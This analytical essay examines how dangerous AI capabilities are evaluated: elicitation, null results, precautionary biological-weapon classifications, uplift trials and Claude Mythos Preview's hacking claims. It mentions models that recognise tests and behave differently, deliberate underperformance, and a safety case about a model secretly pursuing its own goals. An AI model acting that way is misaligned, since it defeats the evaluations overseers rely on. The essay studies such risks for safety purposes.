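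Arguments over low scores are usually about elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A later project gave the same model new scaffolding, meaning the tools and procedures around it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A believer takes this as a warning that any low score may understate what a model can do. A skeptic can say that part of the improvement came from the skilled people who built the scaffolding, and that an attacker without such people might have stayed near 5%.

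Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its hacking suite only after using at least 10 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), and a few tasks took up to 50 million. A tester who stopped at a million would have recorded all of these as failures. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time testers multiplied the budget by the same factor. AISI saw no plateau, so none of the budgets it tried was a natural stopping point.

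Fine-tuning raises the same problem. A former OpenAI employee argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their models because they don't test versions specially trained for a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon. Only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and the author found little public evidence that it had followed through. A skeptic might answer that customers who can reach the model only through a monitored service can't train such a version either. That reply is fair unless someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

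A success is therefore more conclusive than a failure. A verified success shows that the model has the ability under the conditions of the test, and later failures don't change that. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound, since the model may be able to do more. It may be able to do much more if the benchmark is saturated, meaning that strong models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. AISI's narrow hacking suite had this problem with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks.

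A null result, in which the ability did not appear, is subject to the experimenter's regress. Testers can interpret the result only if they know whether they elicited the model's abilities adequately, but the usual sign of adequate elicitation is that the ability appeared. The physicists faced the same problem when a gravitational-wave bar detector registered nothing. Models that can recognize a test add to the doubt, because they may behave differently in tests than in use.

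Barnett and Thiergart conclude that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been adequate, and that a null result is not strong evidence on its own. They make a partial exception for misuse. To rule it out, testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, even if they don't find the limit of what the model can do. That may be feasible against amateurs, especially if the testers can use fine-tuning and versions without safety training. It is much harder against a state, and may be impossible if the worry is a model acting on its own, which might use its abilities better than any human tester can.

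### How much a null result should change someone's mind

Two careful people can read the same null result differently. Suppose they agree, before the test, that there is a 30% chance that a new model can carry out a certain attack. They also agree that the test detects the ability 90% of the time if elicitation is adequate, never detects it if elicitation is inadequate, and has no false positives. They disagree only about *q*, the chance that elicitation was adequate.

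The test finds nothing. A model without the ability always gives this result, and a model with the ability gives it with probability 1 − 0.9*q*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model has the ability is now

0.3(1 − 0.9*q*) / [0.3(1 − 0.9*q*) + 0.7]

Someone who trusts the testers and sets *q* at 0.9 gets 0.057/0.757, or about 8%, while someone who doubts them and sets *q* at 0.3 gets 0.219/0.919, or about 24%. Neither has made a mistake, but the first has come close to dismissing the danger and the second has hardly moved from 30%.

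If the test had found the ability, both readers would have become 100% confident that the model has it, whatever they thought of the testers. This assumes the test has no false positives. If it wrongly credits 5% of models that lack the ability, a success raises the trusting reader's confidence to only 87% and the doubtful reader's to 70%. The asymmetry therefore applies to verified successes.

Repeating the same test is of limited help because prompts and tools that were inadequate the first time will be inadequate every time. However often the test finds nothing, the doubtful reader's estimate cannot fall below about 23%. Kaur similarly argues that an expert who probes a model by hand with a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. A second independent trial requires someone, ideally a different person, to start again from the beginning.

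A confidence bound has the same limitation. Suppose testers let a model attempt an attack 20 times and it never succeeds. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.14. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 14%, but only with the prompts, tools and budget they used. Even under those conditions, the result is compatible with a success rate of 10%, which would give an attacker who made 20 attempts an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

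Larger tests give tighter bounds, and Kaur defends them against critics who think them close to worthless. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to reveal common failures. A model that gave harmful answers to one request in a hundred would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. At one in ten thousand, however, it would have about a 95% chance, so a clean result is almost no evidence against a failure rate that low. These figures assume that the requests are independent. If they come in families of 25 similar requests whose results are even slightly correlated (a correlation of 0.1), the 520 provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

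Kaur's position is more persuasive than dismissing all null results. In the example above, a null result with *q* at 0.9 cut the odds of danger to about a fifth of what they had been, which is substantial evidence. But Barnett and Thiergart are right that a null result helps only if somebody has grounds for the high *q*. Kaur would estimate *q* by running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability.

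### What it means to say that a model can do something

Some disagreements about null results come from the word "can". Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct answer could be luck, so he has to succeed reliably. Failing in bad light wouldn't show that he lacks the ability, and he might identify every vase correctly only because he has seen them all before with their labels on.

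The same cases arise with language models. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task whenever it "tries". These conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and any tools. In their sense, a model tries to do something when its output is best explained as directed at doing it, which requires no will or intention.

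They suggest a practical test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. If an earlier instruction told the model to answer 57 to every question, its answer will not change with the numbers. The tester then discards that output, since the model was not trying to add, and judges its ability on the remaining outputs.

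Much of the asymmetry follows from the phrase "some set of background conditions". A tester can show that a model has the ability by finding one such set, but showing that it lacks the ability requires ruling out all of them, including prompts that nobody has thought of. On this account, refusals and deliberate underperformance are also weak evidence that the ability is missing. If a model refuses every question about explosives, the tester has no attempts to judge and has learned almost nothing about whether it could answer them.

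The account also explains how a developer and a critic can seem to contradict each other when both are right. Suppose that a filter blocks every dangerous answer a model produces. Harding and Sharadin would say that the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability as deployed. A company that says its product can't help with a weapon is talking about the model with its filter, while a critic worried about stolen weights has in mind a thief who could run the model without it.

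Fine-tuning is harder to fit into Harding and Sharadin's analysis. They identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so a fine-tuned version counts as a different model, whereas evaluators usually treat fine-tuning as a way to reveal what the original can do. They also concede that behavior alone may not settle what a model was "trying" to do, and that researchers may have to look inside it. Their analysis makes the question of whether a model has a capability more precise, but competent people can still answer it differently.

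Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence of ability only under a theory of what ability is, and that evaluators rarely state theirs. Most average the results, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which many standardized exams use, treats ability as a hidden quantity and gives more credit for success on hard questions. Other theories divide ability into separate skills, and evaluators using them infer from the pattern of errors which skills are missing.

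To show that the choice matters, Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to the results of seven open models on eight tasks from two benchmarks. They used several wordings of each question, since models are sensitive to phrasing. One model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at checking whether any words in a list belonged to a given category. Under item response theory, its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because the questions in that task were easier. The two theories that infer skills also disagreed. Under one, poor results in recommending films could only be explained by weak social reasoning. Under the other, a lack of world knowledge could also explain them, so the models' estimated social reasoning was markedly higher.

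The experiment's tasks had nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and the models' ranking was mostly the same whether Jo and Wilson averaged the scores or used item response theory. The experiment therefore doesn't show that evaluators can get any answer they like. But a capability threshold is a level of ability, so two evaluators can agree on which of two models is stronger and still disagree about whether either has reached it. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to publish what they take a higher score to mean, and to check whether their conclusions hold under a different theory.

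### From ability to real-world effect

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A believer can say that anyone with access to such a model has an expert on call. A skeptic can accept these results and point out that a beginner still has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly and carry out the advice by hand. The beginner also needs materials and equipment, and some suppliers check their customers.

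How well a hacking result carries over to real targets depends largely on their defenses. A test network may have nobody watching it, whereas a company may have staff who would notice an intruder within the hour. Testers can make their tasks more realistic. AISI's study of multi-step attacks used a simulated corporate network that took 32 steps to break into fully and an industrial control system that took seven. A skeptic can still point to differences from a real target, and a believer can answer that many real targets are badly defended.

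A test can also be unrealistic in a way that makes a model look safe. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because a model would need both some awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert, and Gemini had not shown this combination in tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that a model would need that much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These cases show that a single change can get past ordinary oversight and cause enormous losses without anyone hiding anything. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a model could do such damage on purpose, but they weaken the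 inference that a model without expert stealth can't cause severe harm.

### From effect to threshold

The reviewers also had to decide what "severe harm" meant, because Google DeepMind's safety case did not define it. Elsewhere the company had described it as harm that significantly damages humanity, and had said that society should judge which harms qualify. The reviewers settled on losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. The CrowdStrike failure, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, would count as severe under the reviewers' definition but falls far short of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's framework. Knight Capital's loss falls below both thresholds.

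People who accept the same test results can still disagree about how to read such wording. Someone who believes that a model is dangerous can argue that the wording should be read broadly because thresholds exist to trigger precautions before anyone gets hurt. A skeptic can say that a threshold read broadly enough will cover every useful model, and that the developer chose words like "significantly" to prevent this.

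People also differ over how bad each kind of mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous model would be *L* times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is dangerous are no more than 1 in *L*. Of the two readers of the null result, the trusting one puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 8% and the doubtful one at 24%. If *L* is 10, the trusting reader should release the model and the doubtful one should wait. If *L* is 100, both should wait, and if it is 2, both should release. Readers with different estimates can therefore agree on what to do, and readers with the same estimate can disagree because they have different values of *L* in mind.

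### Putting the assumptions in writing

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. They list three assumptions behind tests of existing models and consider how well a developer could justify each.

| Assumption | If the worry is misuse by people | If the worry is a model acting on its own |
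|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every route to harm | Possible with expert help, but hard for attackers backed by a state | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the substitute task would fail the dangerous one | Possible if testers know the routes as well as attackers do | Unclear, since a model may succeed in ways that bypass the substitute |
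| Testers have drawn out the model's full ability | Possible if testers have access that attackers lack | Unclear at present |

Developers also use evaluations to predict whether their next model will be safe to build, and for this the paper lists seven assumptions. Three repeat those in the table for future models. They are that testers have foreseen the new routes to harm, that their tasks measure the warning signs they are looking for, and that they have elicited those signs adequately. The other four are that

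- the warning signs must appear before the dangerous ability can;
- the gap between the two is long enough for somebody to notice and stop;
- developers track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power;
- their forecasts are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could probably do the tracking. They see no way at present to establish that warning signs must come first or how large the gap is. Forecasters also do not yet have the track record to justify relying on them.

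They want development to stop if a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They also hold that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so applying the rule strictly would stop a great deal of work at once. The rule counts ambiguity against the developer, and readers who think delay is harmful will object to that. The list is useful even to someone who rejects the rule, because it makes people say which assumption they doubt.

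### Truth, usefulness and relevance

In *Three Forms of Interpretative Flexibility*, the sociologists Meyer and Schulz-Schaeffer (2006) distinguish disputes over truth, usefulness and relevance. *Interpretive Flexibility in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (Viard, Gornet and Delarue, 2023) associates disputes over truth with Collins's work on scientific controversies, and disputes over usefulness with the study of technology that Pinch and Bijker helped to found. Meyer and Schulz-Schaeffer added the third category, relevance, to analyze an earlier AI dispute about neural networks.

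Arguments over cheating, memorization and elicitation concern truth, since the parties disagree about what the model did or could do. Arguments over real-world effect are mostly about usefulness. Instructions that greatly help a beginner may be worthless to a trained virologist, so people who have different attackers in mind will give different answers even if they agree on everything the model can do. Arguments are about relevance when someone accepts that a model has an ability that would help an attacker, but denies that this is the danger the threshold was meant to cover. Better tests can do a lot to settle arguments about truth. They help settle arguments about usefulness once people have agreed on who the attacker is and what that person could do without the model. They do little to settle arguments about relevance, because no experiment can establish whether $2 billion of damage counts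 as severe.

Meyer and Schulz-Schaeffer note that the forms of interpretative flexibility can occur together or one after another. A skeptic might first say that a model had memorized the flaws in a hacking test. When testers repeat the result with new flaws, the skeptic says that real networks have defenders. When the model gets past defenders too, the skeptic says that the threshold was never meant to cover attacks of this size. The believer will probably complain that the skeptic keeps changing the standard. That may be true, but all three objections could have been reasonable from the start, and the skeptic may have begun with the one that was easiest to test.

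## Acting before the facts are settled: help with biological weapons

An AI company with a finished model has to decide, often within weeks, whether to release it and with what safeguards. The physicists who argued about Weber's bars had no such decision to make about gravitational waves. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both made this decision without first establishing how much their models could help with biological weapons. They used precautionary classification, treating a model as past a threshold because the developer cannot rule out that it is. This settles the practical dispute, because the developer applies the safeguards even if people still disagree about what the model can do.

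Developers had previously relied on a simpler argument, that a model that did badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, explained why this argument was becoming harder to make. Researchers had released LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting faulty laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts managed with internet access. A developer can't cite poor performance as evidence of safety when a model scores that high. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies ways to control AI systems, predicted in the article that arguments based on a model's inability would fail within a year.

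### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which were meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model, but "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

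The test results were only part of the reason. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to have them ready in time, and it expected to learn from running them. Read literally, the company's rules also required ASL-3 in cases of doubt. As Anthropic explained, a model required the higher standard if it reached the threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below.

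The safeguards included classifiers, separate language models that monitor each exchange and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safety measures. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing put Opus 4 below the threshold. It did not apply them to the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, because that model's improvement over Sonnet 3.7 was smaller.

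OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for users. It treated the release as High capability in biology, which it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company wrote "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model met this definition. Its reasoning differed from Anthropic's. OpenAI had not seen a jump in capability, but its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it argued that a series of improvements could push a model past it even if each looked minor.

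The test results were open to very different interpretations. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that the new model performed much like earlier models such as o3. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it did no better than its predecessors, though every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about common laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier model but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates.

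The strongest sign of progress came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. It gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison in favor of any new model.

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could save graduate students with laboratory experience days of research. But they also thought that an undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgment, and that some of the model's errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months. People on either side of the dispute could cite part of this assessment.

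### Uplift on paper

Both companies had also tried to measure uplift directly. In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. They answered written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, some with only the internet and some with GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made.

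Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that the statistical correction was too strict for a study meant to give early warning. Someone who tests many outcomes will probably find a "significant" one by chance, so researchers often demand stronger evidence for each. The Bonferroni correction limits the combined risk of a false alarm across ten tests to 5% by requiring each test to pass at 0.5%.

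Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make the general case for that objection in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They argue that missing a real danger in this kind of research does more harm than a false alarm, so researchers should report uncorrected results alongside corrected ones. They also want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They fault existing studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for small samples and missing control conditions.

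Anthropic's trial of the Claude 4 models found a larger effect. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the models' system card, plans scored an average of 25% with only the internet, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, with margins of error of more than ten points. The Opus 4 average was about two and a half times the internet-only average. The gap between the two models helps explain why Anthropic treated them differently. But someone who writes a good plan may be unable to carry it out.

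OpenAI ran another written test before releasing ChatGPT agent. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took one-hour quizzes about abrin, a plant toxin, and anthrax. They averaged 44.7% on abrin without the agent and 50.5% with it, and 37.8% and 36.9% on anthrax. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect (0.6 standard deviations). When it tested whether the agent's effect was larger than that, it got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. A test in the opposite direction would give about 0.05 and 0.01, so the data are evidence against an effect that large, though a smaller one remains possible. The contractors used the product with its safeguards on, so the result could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the agent had little to offer.

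### The laboratory trial

Written tests leave out hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to include it. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use chatbots as well as the internet, and blocked chatbots for the other 76.

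The tasks were safe versions of steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

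The chatbots came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. One was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had been unable to clear a month before the trial began.

| Outcome | With chatbots | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
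| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| Estimated effect on a typical task, from a model combining all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result was null. Four people with chatbots and five without them completed the central sequence of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. The secondary results slightly favored the chatbots. People who had them succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the chatbot group completed 21 of them. The combined estimate gives a probability of about 85% that chatbots help at all, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

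### How the two sides read the null result

A skeptic can say that the models made little difference when they were finally tested under realistic conditions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. People who used the chatbots more did no better at cell culture, and the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials during the DNA task. Participants also didn't have to obtain supplies or set up a laboratory, as a real novice would.

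One could object that the trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A reader can use these figures to estimate roughly how much the null result should change their mind. Suppose they start by giving a 50% probability each to no effect and a tripling of the odds. A null result has a 27% chance if the odds tripled and about a 95% chance if nothing changed, so the probability they give to a tripling should fall to about 22%. If they were instead undecided between no effect and a doubling, the probability of a doubling should fall only to about 40%. The chatbot group did slightly worse, which is slightly stronger evidence against an effect than this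 calculation assumes.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest uplift that should concern safety researchers. The upper limit of the interval for the trial's main result is 2.62, so by that standard the trial is still good evidence against dangerous uplift from mid-2025 chatbots to people like the participants. It is less reassuring to anyone who would worry about a doubling, which falls within the interval.

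Believers also object that the models were old. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time its results appeared in February 2026. The same will be true of every trial this slow, so a believer who relies on this objection should say what result, with which model, would count as evidence against the danger. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using earlier trials to learn how the two are related, and to keep human trials for spot checks. Hong and colleagues found a wide gap between benchmark scores and performance in the laboratory, so such predictions would need several more trials to support them.

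The remaining objection concerns the participants, who had four hours of training in using chatbots. In the chatbot group, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to analyze. A trial like this estimates the average effect on ordinary volunteers, whereas the danger may come from a few unusually persistent people. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent also expected people with some laboratory experience to benefit most from it. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". This doesn't show how much Claude helped them, but it suggests that people other than complete beginners are worth testing too. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

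### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers call the underlying problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence good enough. How good it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

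Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses; they can report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. Precautionary classification partly follows this advice, because the company says what it has not established and then acts anyway. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a probability.

Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that Jeffrey's division of labor breaks down earlier, because scientists also make uncertain choices while producing the evidence. One of her examples is a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumors, and counting borderline cases as tumors makes dioxin look more dangerous. The laboratory trial involved a similar choice about 25 participants who dropped out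 or missed too many sessions. Excluding them makes the difference in cell culture significant at the usual 5% level, while counting them as failures does not. Hong and colleagues reported both results, so readers can see how the choice affects the finding.

Kaur's rule for releasing a model already applies Rudner's point, and the same reasoning gives a rule for safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous and *C* the cost of the safeguards, which the developer wastes if the model is safe. *L* is now a loss instead of a ratio: the net loss from leaving the safeguards off a dangerous model, after subtracting the *C* that the developer saved. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C* with safeguards and *pL* without them. The developer should therefore act when

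*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The denominator is the total harm the safeguards would prevent, so the bar is their cost divided by that harm. If *L* is 50 times *C*, the bar is 1/51, or about 2%. Two evaluators who put the danger at 8% and 24%, like the readers of the null result described earlier, should then both want the safeguards. If *L* is only five times *C*, the bar is about 17%, and only the second evaluator should want them. Precaution can therefore end a practical dispute only when nearly everyone's estimate is above the bar.

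The bar also depends on the measure being considered. Suppose withholding the model would cost 20 times as much as the safeguards and prevent the same harm. With *L* at 50*C*, the bar for withholding would be 20/51, or about 39%, and neither evaluator would support it. This may be why both companies released their models with extra protection instead of withholding them.

The less harm the safeguards prevent, the higher the threshold for acting. If they prevented only a tenth of the harm in the first example, the threshold would rise from 2% to about 20%, and the two evaluators would disagree again. OpenAI tested one of the monitors around ChatGPT agent on deliberately difficult examples. The monitor caught 84% of the content it was meant to catch, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. Misses mean that the safeguards prevent less harm, and false alarms add to *C*, mostly by hindering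 biologists doing legitimate work.

Developers can revise their estimate of *C* as they learn more. Anthropic did so in August 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the company blocked about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. It could do this without lowering its estimate of the model's capabilities.

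The rule does not specify whose costs and losses to count. A company bears much of *C*, through computing expenses and lost customers, while the public would bear most of the harm from a biological attack. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore set the threshold for acting too high. The calculation should also include researchers who lose access to a useful tool, and they may reasonably think companies give them too little weight.

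### Objections to precaution

Precaution can become routine. Three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI classified GPT-5 as High in biology in almost the same words, again without definitive evidence. If every new model gets the label, it no longer helps anyone tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The repetition may still be justified, because if OpenAI could not clear one model, it is unlikely to find a stronger successor easier to clear. Developers also do not apply such labels automatically. Anthropic did not apply one to Sonnet 4, and in 2026 it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons.

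A more serious version of this objection is that precaution reduces the value of answering the factual question. A test helps a decision-maker only if some possible result would change the decision. When the bar is 2%, a null result that lowers the probability of danger from 30% to 8% leaves the decision unchanged, and a company that has already paid for its safeguards has little reason to fund an expensive trial. If *L* is large enough, no affordable trial would bring the probability below the bar. Defenders of precaution can answer that a better estimate would still help decide how strict the safeguards should be, and that outsiders can fund trials. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of two funders that Hong and colleagues name.

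A precautionary label can also hide what a developer doesn't know, because "High capability" sounds like a finding. Fortune (2025) wrote that the classification of ChatGPT agent "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which OpenAI had said it could not establish. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, interpreted the label more carefully. It took the label to mean that OpenAI believed there was a risk, and welcomed the decision.

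OpenAI did state its uncertainty in the introduction to the system card, but "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 3% or 60%. Outsiders can't check whether a decision was sensible without some idea of *p*, *C* and *L*, so even rough ranges would help. Separate labels for "shown to be past the threshold" and "not shown to be below it" would also make mistakes like Fortune's less likely.

Some critics suspect that companies call their products dangerously capable for publicity, since the label also advertises the products' power to customers and investors. The usual reply is that the safeguards are expensive. Classifiers use computing power, false alarms annoy paying customers, and Anthropic's decision to cut its blocks by 85% suggests that the annoyance was considerable. But this evidence depends on the safeguards actually being in place. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor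 chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that its biology classifiers had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. This looks more like a lapse than a plan to claim credit for safeguards while avoiding their expense, and contractors are a smaller group than the public. Still, the label did not guarantee the protection that people associated with it. Critics would learn more by checking where the safeguards are running than by arguing about a company's motives.

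### The thresholds in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was judging its models against two thresholds for biology. The lower, CB-1, concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and the higher, CB-2, concerns help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, states that the company treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The question that had been hard to answer for Opus 4 now mattered much less in practice, because Anthropic's strongest models routinely received the safeguards.

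The harder judgment was now whether a model had reached CB-2, the higher threshold. In June Anthropic had said its negative verdict on Claude Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the later Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying and that limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2 but still gave it the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which went beyond the company's basic protections. Anthropic had earlier treated Opus 4 as past a threshold without knowing whether it was. By Opus 5.5, the strength of the safeguards no longer depended entirely on the verdict.

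In November Anthropic reached the same negative verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on difficult scientific scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the virus scenario said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The time savings are also estimates by graders and participants, with no comparison to teams working without the model.

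Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2 but objects to Anthropic's method. He says the company gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers rise moderately with each model, and then decides whether they are high enough, without having said beforehand what number would be. One day a model may improve suddenly, or somebody may find a way around the weaknesses that hold current models back, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

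A developer that asks only whether each new model is much better than its predecessor could also miss a series of smaller improvements that together cross the threshold. The estimated time saving rose by a factor of about 1.8 between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Two more increases of that size would bring it to 48 working days, though neither would look unusual compared with the previous one. OpenAI had this problem in mind when it classified ChatGPT agent on the basis of accumulated small gains.

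Anthropic could answer part of the complaint by naming in advance a result that would count as crossing CB-2, such as a feasibility score that outside experts would find alarming. The definition would also have to stay fixed long enough to compare successive models, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A preset score would work for detecting gradual progress but would protect less against a sudden jump, since the first model to exceed it might do so by a wide margin. To guard against such a jump, developers would still need strong safeguards in place before test results made them necessary.

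## Dividing the question and improving the test: the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar sudden jump, this time in hacking. It said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Critics replied that older and cheaper models could do much the same, and some called the announcement marketing. By June the evidence had largely settled whether the model was much better at writing exploits, but in November people were still arguing about how much better it was at finding flaws.

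### Anthropic's claim

On April 7, Anthropic described "a leap in these cyber skills" in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work.

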